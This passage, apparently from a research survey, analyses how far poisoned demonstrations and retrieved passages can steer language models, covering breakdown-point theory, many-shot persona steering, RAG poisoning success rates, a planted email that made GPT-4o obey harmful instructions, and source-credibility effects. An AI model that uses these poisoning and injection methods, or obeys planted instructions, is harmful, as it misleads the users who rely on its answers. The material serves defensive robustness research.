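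Suppose A is 1 and five demonstrations all have an input of 1 and a label of 2. For a new input of 1, the model predicts 2. Changing one label to 492 moves the prediction to 100. With 50 demonstrations, the false label would have to be 4,902 to get the same prediction. Adding correct demonstrations requires a larger false label, but the breakdown number remains one.

Ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line, has the same flaw. It chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which gives the prediction

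ŷ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs and y lists the labels. This too is a sum of labels with multipliers that don't depend on the labels, so one label with a nonzero multiplier can move it anywhere. In the terms of Huber's analysis, a squared penalty puts no upper limit on an observation's pull. The linear transformer is vulnerable because it has learned an efficient method for clean data that contains no step for detecting outliers.

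### Experiments with GPT-2-style models

Anwar and colleagues then trained 8-layer transformers with softmax attention and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same regression problems. The models received 40 demonstrations, and an optimizer with full access to the model searched for the most effective changes. Changing the input of one demonstration, 2.5% of the total, brought the prediction very close to the attacker's target. Attacks that changed only labels generally needed to alter several demonstrations, whereas changing one label is enough against the linear model.

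The difference suggests that the larger models do not use the same method as the linear one. Applying the theorem's formula to GPT-2-style models made their predictions much worse but did not bring them near the target. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. An attacker who can't inspect the model may therefore find steering much harder than the theorem implies, at least in this setting.

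Longer contexts made models harder to steer when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but made little difference when the proportion was fixed. In this experiment, the share of demonstrations the attacker altered was therefore a better guide to the danger than the number. Adding layers did not consistently make models harder to steer.

Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs, worked better. Models trained against three altered demonstrations became substantially more resistant to attacks that altered seven. Briefly applying this training to a finished model worked about as well as using it from the start. Accuracy on clean data fell slightly after training against attacks on inputs and moderately after training against attacks on labels. Resistance to one type of attack carried over only partly to the other, and a stronger search might still find attacks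 that the search used here missed. Even so, the result is encouraging, since designing robust regression methods by hand has taken statisticians decades.

### Later results and what their attackers may change

Later theoretical work gives more favourable results, but often because its attackers are weaker. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows only demonstrations with correct labels. The attacker repeats an example that closely resembles the new input but lies just across the boundary between two classes. The paper proves that deeper linear transformers withstand more of these repetitions, because they can take many small correction steps instead of one large one.

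They saw the same trend in real language models. Before asking for a tennis player's best sport, they repeated a true sentence that the player was not good at basketball. The smallest of three GPT-2 models answered "basketball" after 2 repetitions, the middle one after 8 and the largest after 11. Anwar and colleagues found no such benefit from depth, but their attacker could insert arbitrary falsehoods. Depth may protect against misleading emphasis but not against extreme values.

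In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker corrupt a fraction α of the demonstrations, but not the new input. Each corrupted input contains an added pattern, such as an inserted phrase, and its label can be either +1 or −1. The researchers guarantee accurate predictions from a one-layer linear transformer when α is below one half. This doesn't contradict the single-example theorem, because the labels are restricted to those two values and the added patterns have limited size. The attacker can't give one demonstration an extreme label such as 492, and so has to corrupt many.

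Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, adds a gate that can reduce a demonstration's weight to almost nothing. If a fraction p of the training demonstrations contained corrupting patterns, and prompts are equally long in training and use, the guarantee for Mamba holds when the fraction α of corrupted demonstrations in the prompt is below p, which can be close to 1. In an experiment with p = 0.6, Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% of the demonstrations were corrupted, while the linear transformer failed once more than half were corrupted.

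Mamba can exceed the one-half limit because the attacker can't perfectly imitate an honest source. Every corrupted demonstration carries a mark related to marks seen in training, and the gate learns to filter it out. The guarantee doesn't cover false demonstrations without such a mark. The gain was also modest in a test on film reviews with six of eight demonstrations corrupted. Mamba classified 73.9% of reviews correctly when the corrupted demonstrations were placed randomly, compared with 70.0% for the linear transformer. Mamba's accuracy fell to 72.0% when they came immediately before the new review, because the gate also favours recent text.

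Two other results from 2026 concern robustness in this kind of learning but do not measure the attacker's share of the context. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) prove that the shift a linear transformer can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of its attention head size. Their adversary shifts the whole distribution of tasks rather than choosing individual demonstrations to corrupt, so the theorem gives no breakdown number and is only weak evidence that a larger model would resist one well-written false passage.

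Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that a sufficiently deep linear transformer can approach the lowest possible error under attack, even on tasks absent from its training. The model must be adversarially trained on many tasks and then given many demonstrations of the new one. Ordinary training generally can't achieve this, even with unlimited data. But the proof assumes that the attacker can change only the new input, by a limited amount, and that every demonstration is clean, so a model with this guarantee could still be defenceless against a single poisoned demonstration.

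### Evidence and instructions

So far, the attacker's items have been evidence, either a passage that names a mountain or a demonstration with a label. Other items can outvote this evidence if the aggregator limits each item's influence. The linear transformer fails because it has no such limit, and replacing its average with a median would fix the toy example.

A retrieved passage can also instruct the model to give a particular answer. If the model obeys, it stops weighing the honest passages. Nine passages that name Everest don't tell the model to ignore an instruction in the tenth. In a test by Chang and colleagues, a single planted email among many legitimate ones led GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to carry out a harmful instruction in over 80% of trials.

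If a model obeys a planted instruction with probability p, the attacker steers the answer at least that often, however many honest passages the context contains. More text might lower p by drawing attention away from the instruction, but no majority of honest sources brings it to zero. The attention formula scores tokens from the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages in the same way, so any difference in their authority has to come from training or from the software around the model.

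The two can be hard to tell apart. A genuine correction notice may mark earlier pages as out of date, and a careful reader would then give those pages less weight. Because the notice is evidence about other evidence, it can reasonably outweigh many pages. A model that ignored all such notices would miss real corrections, but accepting them all would let one anonymous page discredit the rest. To tell genuine notices from false ones, the model needs some reason to trust the source beyond the text of the notice itself.

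## How influence grows with the number of examples

An attacker whose text doesn't dominate the context can add more text. Whether this works depends on how the model's answer changes as evidence accumulates. For demonstrations, a fairly simple formula describes this change well. It treats the model as weighing two explanations of what it has read.

### Belief updating and the tipping point

Suppose a model normally behaves one way and the attacker's demonstrations all show another. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the new behaviour after N demonstrations are its starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the demonstrations are under the new behaviour than under the old. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so if each demonstration were equally informative, the log-odds would rise linearly with N.

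In practice they rise more slowly, because later demonstrations add less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume that the nth demonstration adds an amount proportional to n^(−α). Adding up N of these amounts gives, approximately,

log-odds of the new behaviour = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds before any demonstrations, and it is negative if the model resists the new behaviour. The strength per example is γ, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. The probability of the new behaviour is then

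p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + γN^(1−α)))).

This curve is S-shaped. It stays near 0 while the log-odds are strongly negative, climbs steeply around even odds and flattens near 1. The tipping point N* is where the log-odds reach zero, so γN^(1−α) = −b and

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

For example, with hypothetical values of b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, N* = 8² = 64 demonstrations. Doubling the resistance to b = −8 quadruples N* to 16² = 256.

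| Demonstrations | Probability when b = −4 | Probability when b = −8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 73% | 5% |
| 256 | 98% | 50% |

A developer who tested the less resistant model with 16 hostile demonstrations would see only a small effect, although 100 would usually succeed. Increasing resistance raises N* more when returns diminish quickly. Doubling resistance doubles N* if α is 0 but multiplies it by 16 if α is 0.75.

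### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and each set has a persona that the model normally avoids, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers sampled 100 random sequences at each length. They also added a vector of varying strength to the model's internal activations, which shifts b in the formula. An attacker who only supplies text can't do this, but it tests whether the effects of starting resistance and accumulated evidence are additive.

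The formula's predictions closely approximated the held-out data. Predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones, and predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. The tipping-point correlation was 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, so the larger model was easier to influence. Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt permuted sentiment labels for financial news than to adopt personas.

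The held-out data behind these correlations came from new strengths of the internal vector rather than longer contexts, so the test doesn't show that short contexts can predict the effect of long ones. The formula also describes averages over random demonstrations, so an attacker who picks the most persuasive ones may reach the tipping point sooner.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, applied the same formula to a task with conflicting evidence in the context. They arranged 16 words on a grid or around a ring and generated text by stepping at random between neighbouring words. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the text with a valid neighbour of the last word. When the researchers interleaved stretches of text from both arrangements, the tipping point for the grid came later as the ring's share grew.

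They interpret this as competition between two beliefs. But their formula replaces N with the amount of grid text alone, so it predicts a delay even if the ring text only takes up space. If half the context comes from the ring, the context must be twice as long to contain the same amount of grid text. In one of their two conditions, the fitted starting resistance was also at the edge of its permitted range, so that estimate is unreliable.

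Both b and γ differ between models, so a tipping point measured on one model is a poor guide to another's. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown flips of a biased coin broadly follow Bayes' rule, and that most of their errors come from poor starting beliefs. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models up to 100 flips and found that smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often became overconfident. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence multiplied the odds of the true outcome by about 2.7 in one Qwen3 model but only 1.4 in Claude Opus 5.

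### Correct examples that mislead

An attacker's demonstrations don't have to be false. In the experiments on context hijacking by Li and colleagues, repeating a true sentence about a tennis player changed GPT-2's answer, and larger versions needed more repetitions. Their theory concerns a linear transformer that starts from an answer learned in training and takes one correction step per layer. If the model has L layers and trained on contexts of n examples, the best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), so a handful of misleading examples barely moves it. For larger numbers of misleading examples N, the upper bound on its error rate is

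c₁ − c₂(1 − κNd/(nL))^L,

where d is the number of input dimensions, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and κ stands for factors that the theory doesn't specify.

The bound rises with N and falls with more layers or longer training contexts, but adding layers soon makes little difference. If κNd/n is 0.5, the term raised to the power L is 0.56 with two layers and 0.60 with eight, and it can't exceed 0.61 with any number of layers. Beyond that, the bound improves only if the model trains on longer contexts. The GPT-2 results alone can't confirm the role of depth, because the versions with more layers are also larger in other ways.

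When the researchers trained linear transformers and added misleading examples, accuracy fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. Steering the models to the wrong answer would have pushed accuracy well below 50%, so the attack degraded the answers without reliably reversing them. Accuracy fell more slowly in models with more layers or longer training contexts.

Correct demonstrations can also lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations but kept every example correct. Performance on sentiment, logic and mathematical word problems could still fall substantially, especially in smaller models and when they altered a larger proportion of the demonstrations. A filter that removes only false examples would miss these altered demonstrations.

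### Long conversations and long reading

Text can also change a model's stated opinions without giving it examples to imitate. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked the question again. In the debate and persuasion tasks, another model argued with them for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to comply with a potentially unsafe request. In the other tasks, the models read political writing or researched its authors, then answered survey questions on policy. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed.

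| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The first two columns are not directly comparable with the last two because the questions differed. The smallest changes may partly reflect randomness in the models' answers. Not every change is a failure, since Claude often refused the unsafe requests and so was more likely to convince the other model that they were harmful.

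Longer contexts didn't always produce larger shifts. In conversation, most changes in stated opinion came early, while the models' choices of action kept changing over more rounds. In tests with 5,000 to 80,000 tokens of reading, conservative texts generally had more effect as they got longer, but progressive texts tended to change an answer early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

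It is unclear how much of the text was needed to change the answers. In a smaller test with three conservative texts and ten questions, reading the texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers. Redacting the 200 most relevant sentences left the figure at 90%, and Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. Yet the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 76.7% of Grok's answers, and the same 200 redactions cut DeepSeek's figure from 16.7% to 6.7%. A short extract can evidently have much of the effect of a long text, even if the long text would still change answers without it.

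### Number or share

In the persona experiments, every demonstration supported the attacker's behaviour, so only the model's initial resistance stood in the way. The formula has no term for honest demonstrations that support the original behaviour. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues suggests one, although they didn't test it. It scores each behaviour by the number of demonstrations that contradict it. If a share s of the N demonstrations supports the attacker and the rest oppose, this gives

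log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)(2s − 1).

The attacker's share of the demonstrations then determines whether the evidence raises or lowers the log-odds, and by how much depends on the number of demonstrations. With b = −4 and the other illustrative values unchanged, the tipping point is 64 demonstrations if the attacker controls all of them, 256 at 75% and 1,600 at 60%. An attacker who controls half or less never reaches the tipping point, because adding demonstrations in the same proportion doesn't raise the log-odds.

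*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) is the best test of how the share and number of correct demonstrations work together. It tested every combination of five proportions of correct demonstrations and five context lengths in seven models of about a billion parameters. More demonstrations helped most of the models when 75% were correct and hurt when 25% or none were, as the extended formula predicts. But performance mostly levelled off after eight demonstrations, so beyond that point the share mattered much more than the number. The wrong labels were random, so the experiment measured how much they degraded the models' answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced every label according to a consistent false rule, all seven models learned to follow it.

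Larger models have generally been easier to steer with false labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a rising share of the labels. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Training to follow instructions made Google's PaLM models more resistant, and their accuracy never fell below chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that flipped labels affected larger models more. In context hijacking, larger models are harder to steer, probably because a repeated sentence about basketball doesn't give a capable model a rule to learn, as flipped labels do.

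Corrupted examples in the minority can still do more damage than the extended formula predicts. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked four models with up to 8 billion parameters to infer a rule from demonstrations, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. Corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. Of the answers that changed from right to wrong in the arithmetic task, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B followed the corrupted rule, so the false example often steered the model's answer.

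The extended formula gives every demonstration the same weight, so seven correct ones should easily outweigh one false one. In these models, however, the effect of the same corruption depended on its position. Jiao and colleagues traced this to attention heads that favour certain positions, and disabling a small number of heads improved performance by more than 10%. The models were more robust than a linear transformer, in which one false example can force any prediction, but much less robust than a majority vote.

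Models may also divide their probability between rules. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, trained a small GPT-2 model on one task at a time, then mixed demonstrations of two tasks in a single prompt. The model gave each task's answer a probability close to that task's share of the demonstrations. The extended formula gives very different results in long contexts. With no initial resistance and a 60% share for the attacker, it gives the attacker's answer a probability of 73% after 100 demonstrations and almost 100% after 10,000. A model that matched the demonstration shares would give it 60% in both cases.

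If a model's answer probabilities exactly matched the mix of tasks in its demonstrations and the software sampled answers at random, an attacker with 10% of the demonstrations would steer about 10% of the answers, and no share would be small enough to be safe. If the software always took the most probable answer, the attacker would need a larger share of the demonstrations than any other task had. Large pretrained models match the mix only roughly. For example, given equal numbers of demonstrations for each task, Llama-3 70B still favoured writing sums in digits over words.

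It can therefore be misleading to count false demonstrations without considering the honest part of the context. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical study of demonstrations with corrupted instructions, finds that the model's success depends on whether the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the total harm from the corruptions. Adding honest demonstrations can overcome a fixed number of corrupted ones, but may not help if the number of corrupted ones grows at the same rate. The regression experiments by Anwar and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

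### When one item reports many observations

The same evidence can carry very different weight depending on how the text presents it. All of these counts leave this out because they treat a demonstration as a fixed unit of evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarized as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. A smaller change meant that the earlier evidence had more weight.

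An ideal reasoner would give both the written-out tosses and the summary the weight of 64 tosses. The models gave the written-out tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary between 9 and 151. When asked how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads, Qwen3.8-27B gave the written-out tosses a weight of 38 and the summary a weight of 151. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to the correct weight than those with 8 billion. In several models, 16 new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when they were reported as a count as when they were written out.

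An attacker may therefore gain more from one sentence that reports many observations than from supplying the observations themselves. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down and added the counts, and the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses whether they were listed separately or reported in one sentence. Reasoning corrects the weighting but doesn't check the evidence, since the answers followed the written total even when it contained a miscount. An attacker still needs only one item to falsely report 10,000 observations.

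## How answers change as more retrieved passages are false

Developers use demonstrations to give the model a pattern to continue, but they usually tell it to believe retrieved passages. Researchers have used two methods to measure how many of those passages an attacker needs to control. Some falsify passages that the retriever has already found, so they know exactly how many are false. Others add false passages to the corpus and let the retriever choose, which is closer to most real attacks but gives the researchers less control over the attacker's share of the context.

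### Altering one, two or three passages

Fasolino gave Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and falsified passages after retrieval using three automatic rules: swapping a name for another of the same kind, changing a number, or inserting a "not". Each rule was tested at three requested amounts of corruption on 49 questions (12 of them repeats), with three repetitions, for 1,323 runs. Another 588 control runs brought the total to 1,911 answers.

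An answer counted as fooled if the model was right with the clean passages but not with the altered ones. The fooled rate covers only the runs in which the model was right with the clean passages, while the last two rows of the table cover all runs.

| Passages actually altered | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of runs | 418 | 511 | 289 | 105 |
| Fooled | 0.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
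| 95% interval for the fooled rate | 0.0–1.3% | 25.0–47.6% | 40.1–66.5% | 51.5–92.0% |
| Repeated a false value | 0.0% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Declined to answer | 31.3% | 34.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

The model lost more than a third of its correct answers when one of three passages was altered. A majority vote among three passages that all contained the answer would have lost none, but for many questions probably only one or two passages contained it, so a single edit could remove most of the true evidence. The second and third altered passages each added about 18 points to the loss, with no sudden jump when false passages became the majority.

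The intervals are wide because there were only 37 distinct questions. The intervals for one and two altered passages overlap, but those for one and three don't. The columns also contain different mixtures of questions, because some passages contained nothing that a rule could alter. In the 418 runs where nothing could be altered, the model declined to answer 31.3% of the time, compared with 12.2% for clean passages across all the questions. The passages in those runs were evidently less useful to begin with, so some of the difference between columns may come from the questions rather than the attack.

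The model repeated false values most often when two passages were false, but refusals kept rising when all three were. Fasolino suggests that the model asserts less overall, including the falsehood, once all its evidence is corrupt. This is plausible, but the fall in repetition rests on few runs. The 15.2% for three altered passages represents 16 runs in which the model repeated the falsehood. About nine of these came from the number rule, which rarely altered all three passages, but the model repeated the false number whenever all three were altered. The model almost never repeated an inserted "not" (1.1% of runs, probably an underestimate), so simply denying the truth made answers worse without steering them.

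The first version's supposedly clean baseline contained an altered passage because of a programming error. The software converted the requested share of corruption p into a number of passages with the formula

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋),

which never gives zero. Requests for 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of the passages therefore targeted one, one, two and three. In the supposed baseline, 14 answers changed from right to wrong and only one changed from wrong to right. Fasolino put this down to randomness in the model's output and overly strict scoring, until a reviewer objected that randomness wouldn't be so lopsided. In the new version, 147 pairs of runs used identical prompts. The two answers matched word for word in 88.4% of pairs, and the model was right 115 times in one set and 114 in the other. Random changes roughly cancelled out, as the reviewer had expected.

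In the controls, retrieval also lowered this model's accuracy, from 83.7% without passages to 77.6% with clean ones. The gap is approximate because the two conditions needed different instructions. The model got eight questions wrong that it could answer from memory, because the retriever failed to find the relevant passage and the model followed its instruction to use only the retrieved passages. The same instruction makes the fooled rates hard to generalize, since the model did not weigh false passages against what it already knew. A developer who let the model use its own knowledge would probably see lower rates on famous facts like these.

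### From five poisoned passages to one

Most studies add poisoned passages to the corpus and report an attack success rate, the percentage of trials in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues added five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set, and the retriever gave the model the five top-ranked passages. PaLM 2, then one of Google's leading models, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The figure was 99% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 91% for MS MARCO, which draws on web documents.

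The five texts for a question made up about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus, but about 96% of what the retriever gave the model was poisoned. The main experiment therefore shows that an attacker can take over a context by adding very little text to the corpus. It gives little evidence about how much of the context the attacker needs to control, although the results are often taken to mean that a tiny share of false text is enough.

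A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix addresses that question. It fixed the number of poisoned texts among the five that PaLM 2 received.

| Poisoned texts among five | Share of retrieved texts | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

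One false text in five steered about half of the answers. As in Fasolino's results, the first false text had the largest effect, and there was no threshold at the point where half of the texts were false. In most cases, each additional false text steered fewer additional answers, partly because few answers remained to change.

The scoring probably inflates the rates somewhat, for two reasons. First, a trial counted as a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When the researchers checked answers by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In one disputed case, GPT-4 gave the false name as true only in an alternate universe and then named the real composer. Second, PaLM 2 answered only 70% of these questions correctly without any attack, so for the other 30% the attacker had no correct answer to overcome.

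By 2025, researchers were designing attacks that used a single poisoned text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* allowed one poisoned text per question and again retrieved five texts. With this limit, the earlier attack succeeded in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the question collection and which of four OpenAI models answered, which is broadly in line with the first row of the table. Texts designed to work alone succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases.

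*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates with a different design. Averaged over six models, one false document among five retrieved steered 87.0% of answers on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. According to the paper, a lone false document has to overcome language models' tendencies to favour answers that several passages repeat and answers that agree with what they learned in training. Both tendencies may well exist, but they gave the models little protection in these tests.

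The attacker's single text often competed with fewer than four texts that supported the correct answer. For 50 of the Natural Questions, *Practical Poisoning Attacks* counted how many of the top five texts supported the correct answer when there was no attack. For most questions, fewer than three did. The attacker's share was often a third or a half when counting only useful evidence, as Xiang and colleagues recommend.

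Attack success rates stayed similar when the number of retrieved texts rose from 5 to 30, which cut the attacker's share from 20% to 3.3%. The lower-ranked texts may rarely contain the answer, so a better test is to supply more correct evidence. When the researchers did this on Natural Questions, the success rate of the older attack fell from 69% to 14%, but the two versions of the newer one fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Adding correct evidence evidently works much better against ordinary false passages than against passages designed to override the others.

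Newer models, at least the smaller ones, are still vulnerable. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned documents per question. On HotpotQA, they steered 61.8% of answers from GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% from Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged across a range of defences. Together, the poisoned documents made up between 0.011% and 0.037% of each corpus, but at least half of the retrieved set. Adding more doesn't always help an attacker, because a filter can often detect a group of similar documents more easily than a single one.

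### When there are several right answers

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test set of 500 ambiguous questions, each with one to three right answers. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one right answer for the basketball player and another for the professor of the same name. Each question comes with an average of 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a right answer. Up to two of the others are false and up to two are irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the false ones. A model that picks only the best-supported answer will therefore get questions with several right answers wrong, even without an attacker.

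Models do badly on this test. When given all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. Several kinds of failure lower these scores, including overlooking a right answer, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

To isolate the effect of false documents, the researchers took 200 questions that each had two right answers, with one document supporting each answer. They then added one, two or three documents supporting a false alternative, which raised the false share from a third to a half and then to 60%. Llama's score with a single prompt fell by 46%. A decline was to be expected, because each right answer had only one supporting document and the false answer had at least as many. Counting documents could not have identified the right answers, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge or on flaws in the false documents.

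Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, MADAM-RAG, in which copies of a model debate the evidence. Each copy first answers from one document alone. An aggregator, here another call to the model, reads all the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The copies read this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. Because the copies read documents separately in the first round, a right answer supported by only one document can enter the debate before the copies are exposed to the majority's answer.

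The debate raised RAMDocs scores by 1.8 points for Llama, 5.8 for Qwen and 3.0 for GPT-4o-mini. It also scored highest at each level of false documents in the 200-question test, though its score also fell as more documents were false. But it doesn't put a provable limit on any document's influence. The aggregator reads all the answers together and every copy then receives its summary, so a persuasive false document can still affect every copy from the second round on.

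Another test used no false documents. Each question had two correct answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the imbalance grew, Llama left out the answer with less support more often, and its score with a single prompt fell by up to 8%. The debate reduced this loss. An attacker could therefore degrade an answer by supplying only accurate documents for one side, much as true but misleading demonstrations can change a model's prediction.

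### What the model already knows

Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 questions from FaithEval, an earlier benchmark in which some documents contain subtle factual changes. Each question has one right answer, and the comparison includes models given no documents.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
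| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

Reading the documents, which mixed true and false text, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by ten points and raised Qwen's by twelve. For Llama, the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. All three models did best in the debate, so the documents contained useful evidence that the models failed to extract when they read everything at once.

Prior knowledge doesn't reliably protect models from false passages, even when they are free to use it. Jung and colleagues think GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 probably already had knowledge relevant to HotpotQA, an old benchmark, yet their attack still steered more than half of the answers. Models have much less prior knowledge to use on questions about recent events or a company's private records. Most of the experiments here used well-known facts, so their success rates may underestimate how often attacks would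 succeed on the questions where people need retrieval most.

Zou and colleagues found cases in which all five retrieved texts were poisoned but the model still answered correctly, because a text meant to replace the right answer also mentioned it. Such a text counts towards the attacker's share but partly supports the correct answer.

### Equal counts with unequal weight

Experiments with a single text show that false passages can differ greatly in their effect on the answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* also tested random-character texts optimized only for retrieval. These reached the top five almost every time, so they occupied the same 20% of the retrieved set as the other attacks, but they succeeded in only 1% to 10% of cases, compared with 98% for the best texts. In the earlier study by Zou and colleagues, five texts that merely repeated the question filled the context but produced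 the attacker's answer only 3% of the time on Natural Questions.

Even coherent text can carry little weight. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) measured how much influence a source gains from the way it presents the same claim. They gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources reported conflicting numbers, and asked for a single best estimate. The topics included a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and how common an infection was. The experiment varied each source independently, with more than a million trials across 2,304 conditions.

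Every source s reported one of two values, which can be labelled + and −. Its influence is the difference that this makes to the model's average estimate ŷ,

Δₛ = |E[ŷ | s = +] − E[ŷ | s = −]|,

and its share of influence is Δₛ divided by the sum of the four influences. If the model weighted the sources equally, each would have 25%. The table gives the range across the six models for one source, an analyst, whose message was the only one that changed in style.

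| How the analyst presented the number | Customer retention | Advertising | Infection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare claim | 17–29% | 33–45% | 29–44% |
| Sound method, no statistics | 33–60% | 52–77% | 51–76% |
| Sound method, valid statistics | 44–72% | 56–92% | 62–90% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | 40–60% | 58–92% | 65–95% |

Describing a method was enough to give the analyst more than an equal share of influence in every case, and often more than the other three sources combined. It is reasonable to give a well-documented estimate extra weight, but the statistics in the last row could not have come from the method described. For example, one 95% confidence interval ran from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customer accounts. A correct interval for that many accounts would be more than fifty times wider. In the advertising and infection conversations, the analyst had at least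 as much influence with the impossible statistics as with the valid ones in all six models.

Pradhan and Goley write that a bare claim has at most an equal share (25%), but in their figures its share is higher than that for every model in two of the three conversations. Better presentation therefore increases the share by less than their description implies, though the increase is still large. The shares are also averages that include cases where other sources agreed with the analyst.

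A second measure deals with the case closest to a lone poisoned passage, in which the analyst contradicts everyone else. If a is the analyst's number and c the average of the other three, the index

(ŷ − c)/(a − c)

is 0 when the model follows the others and 1 when it follows the analyst. A plain average of all four numbers gives 0.25. With impossible statistics, the index was 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for Qwen 32B. If the other three sources put retention at 46% on average and the analyst put it at 75%, an index of 0.67 would mean an estimate of about 65%. The median of four such numbers would stay close to 46%. Opus was thus easier for a lone source to move than a simple average is, and the average already has the lowest possible breakdown point.

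When asked to review the retention estimate alone, all six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. They did far worse on the advertising statistic, which takes specialist knowledge to refute. In the four-source conversations, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the retention interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and questioning it didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once called the interval suspicious but still settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%, when the other sources averaged about 82%.

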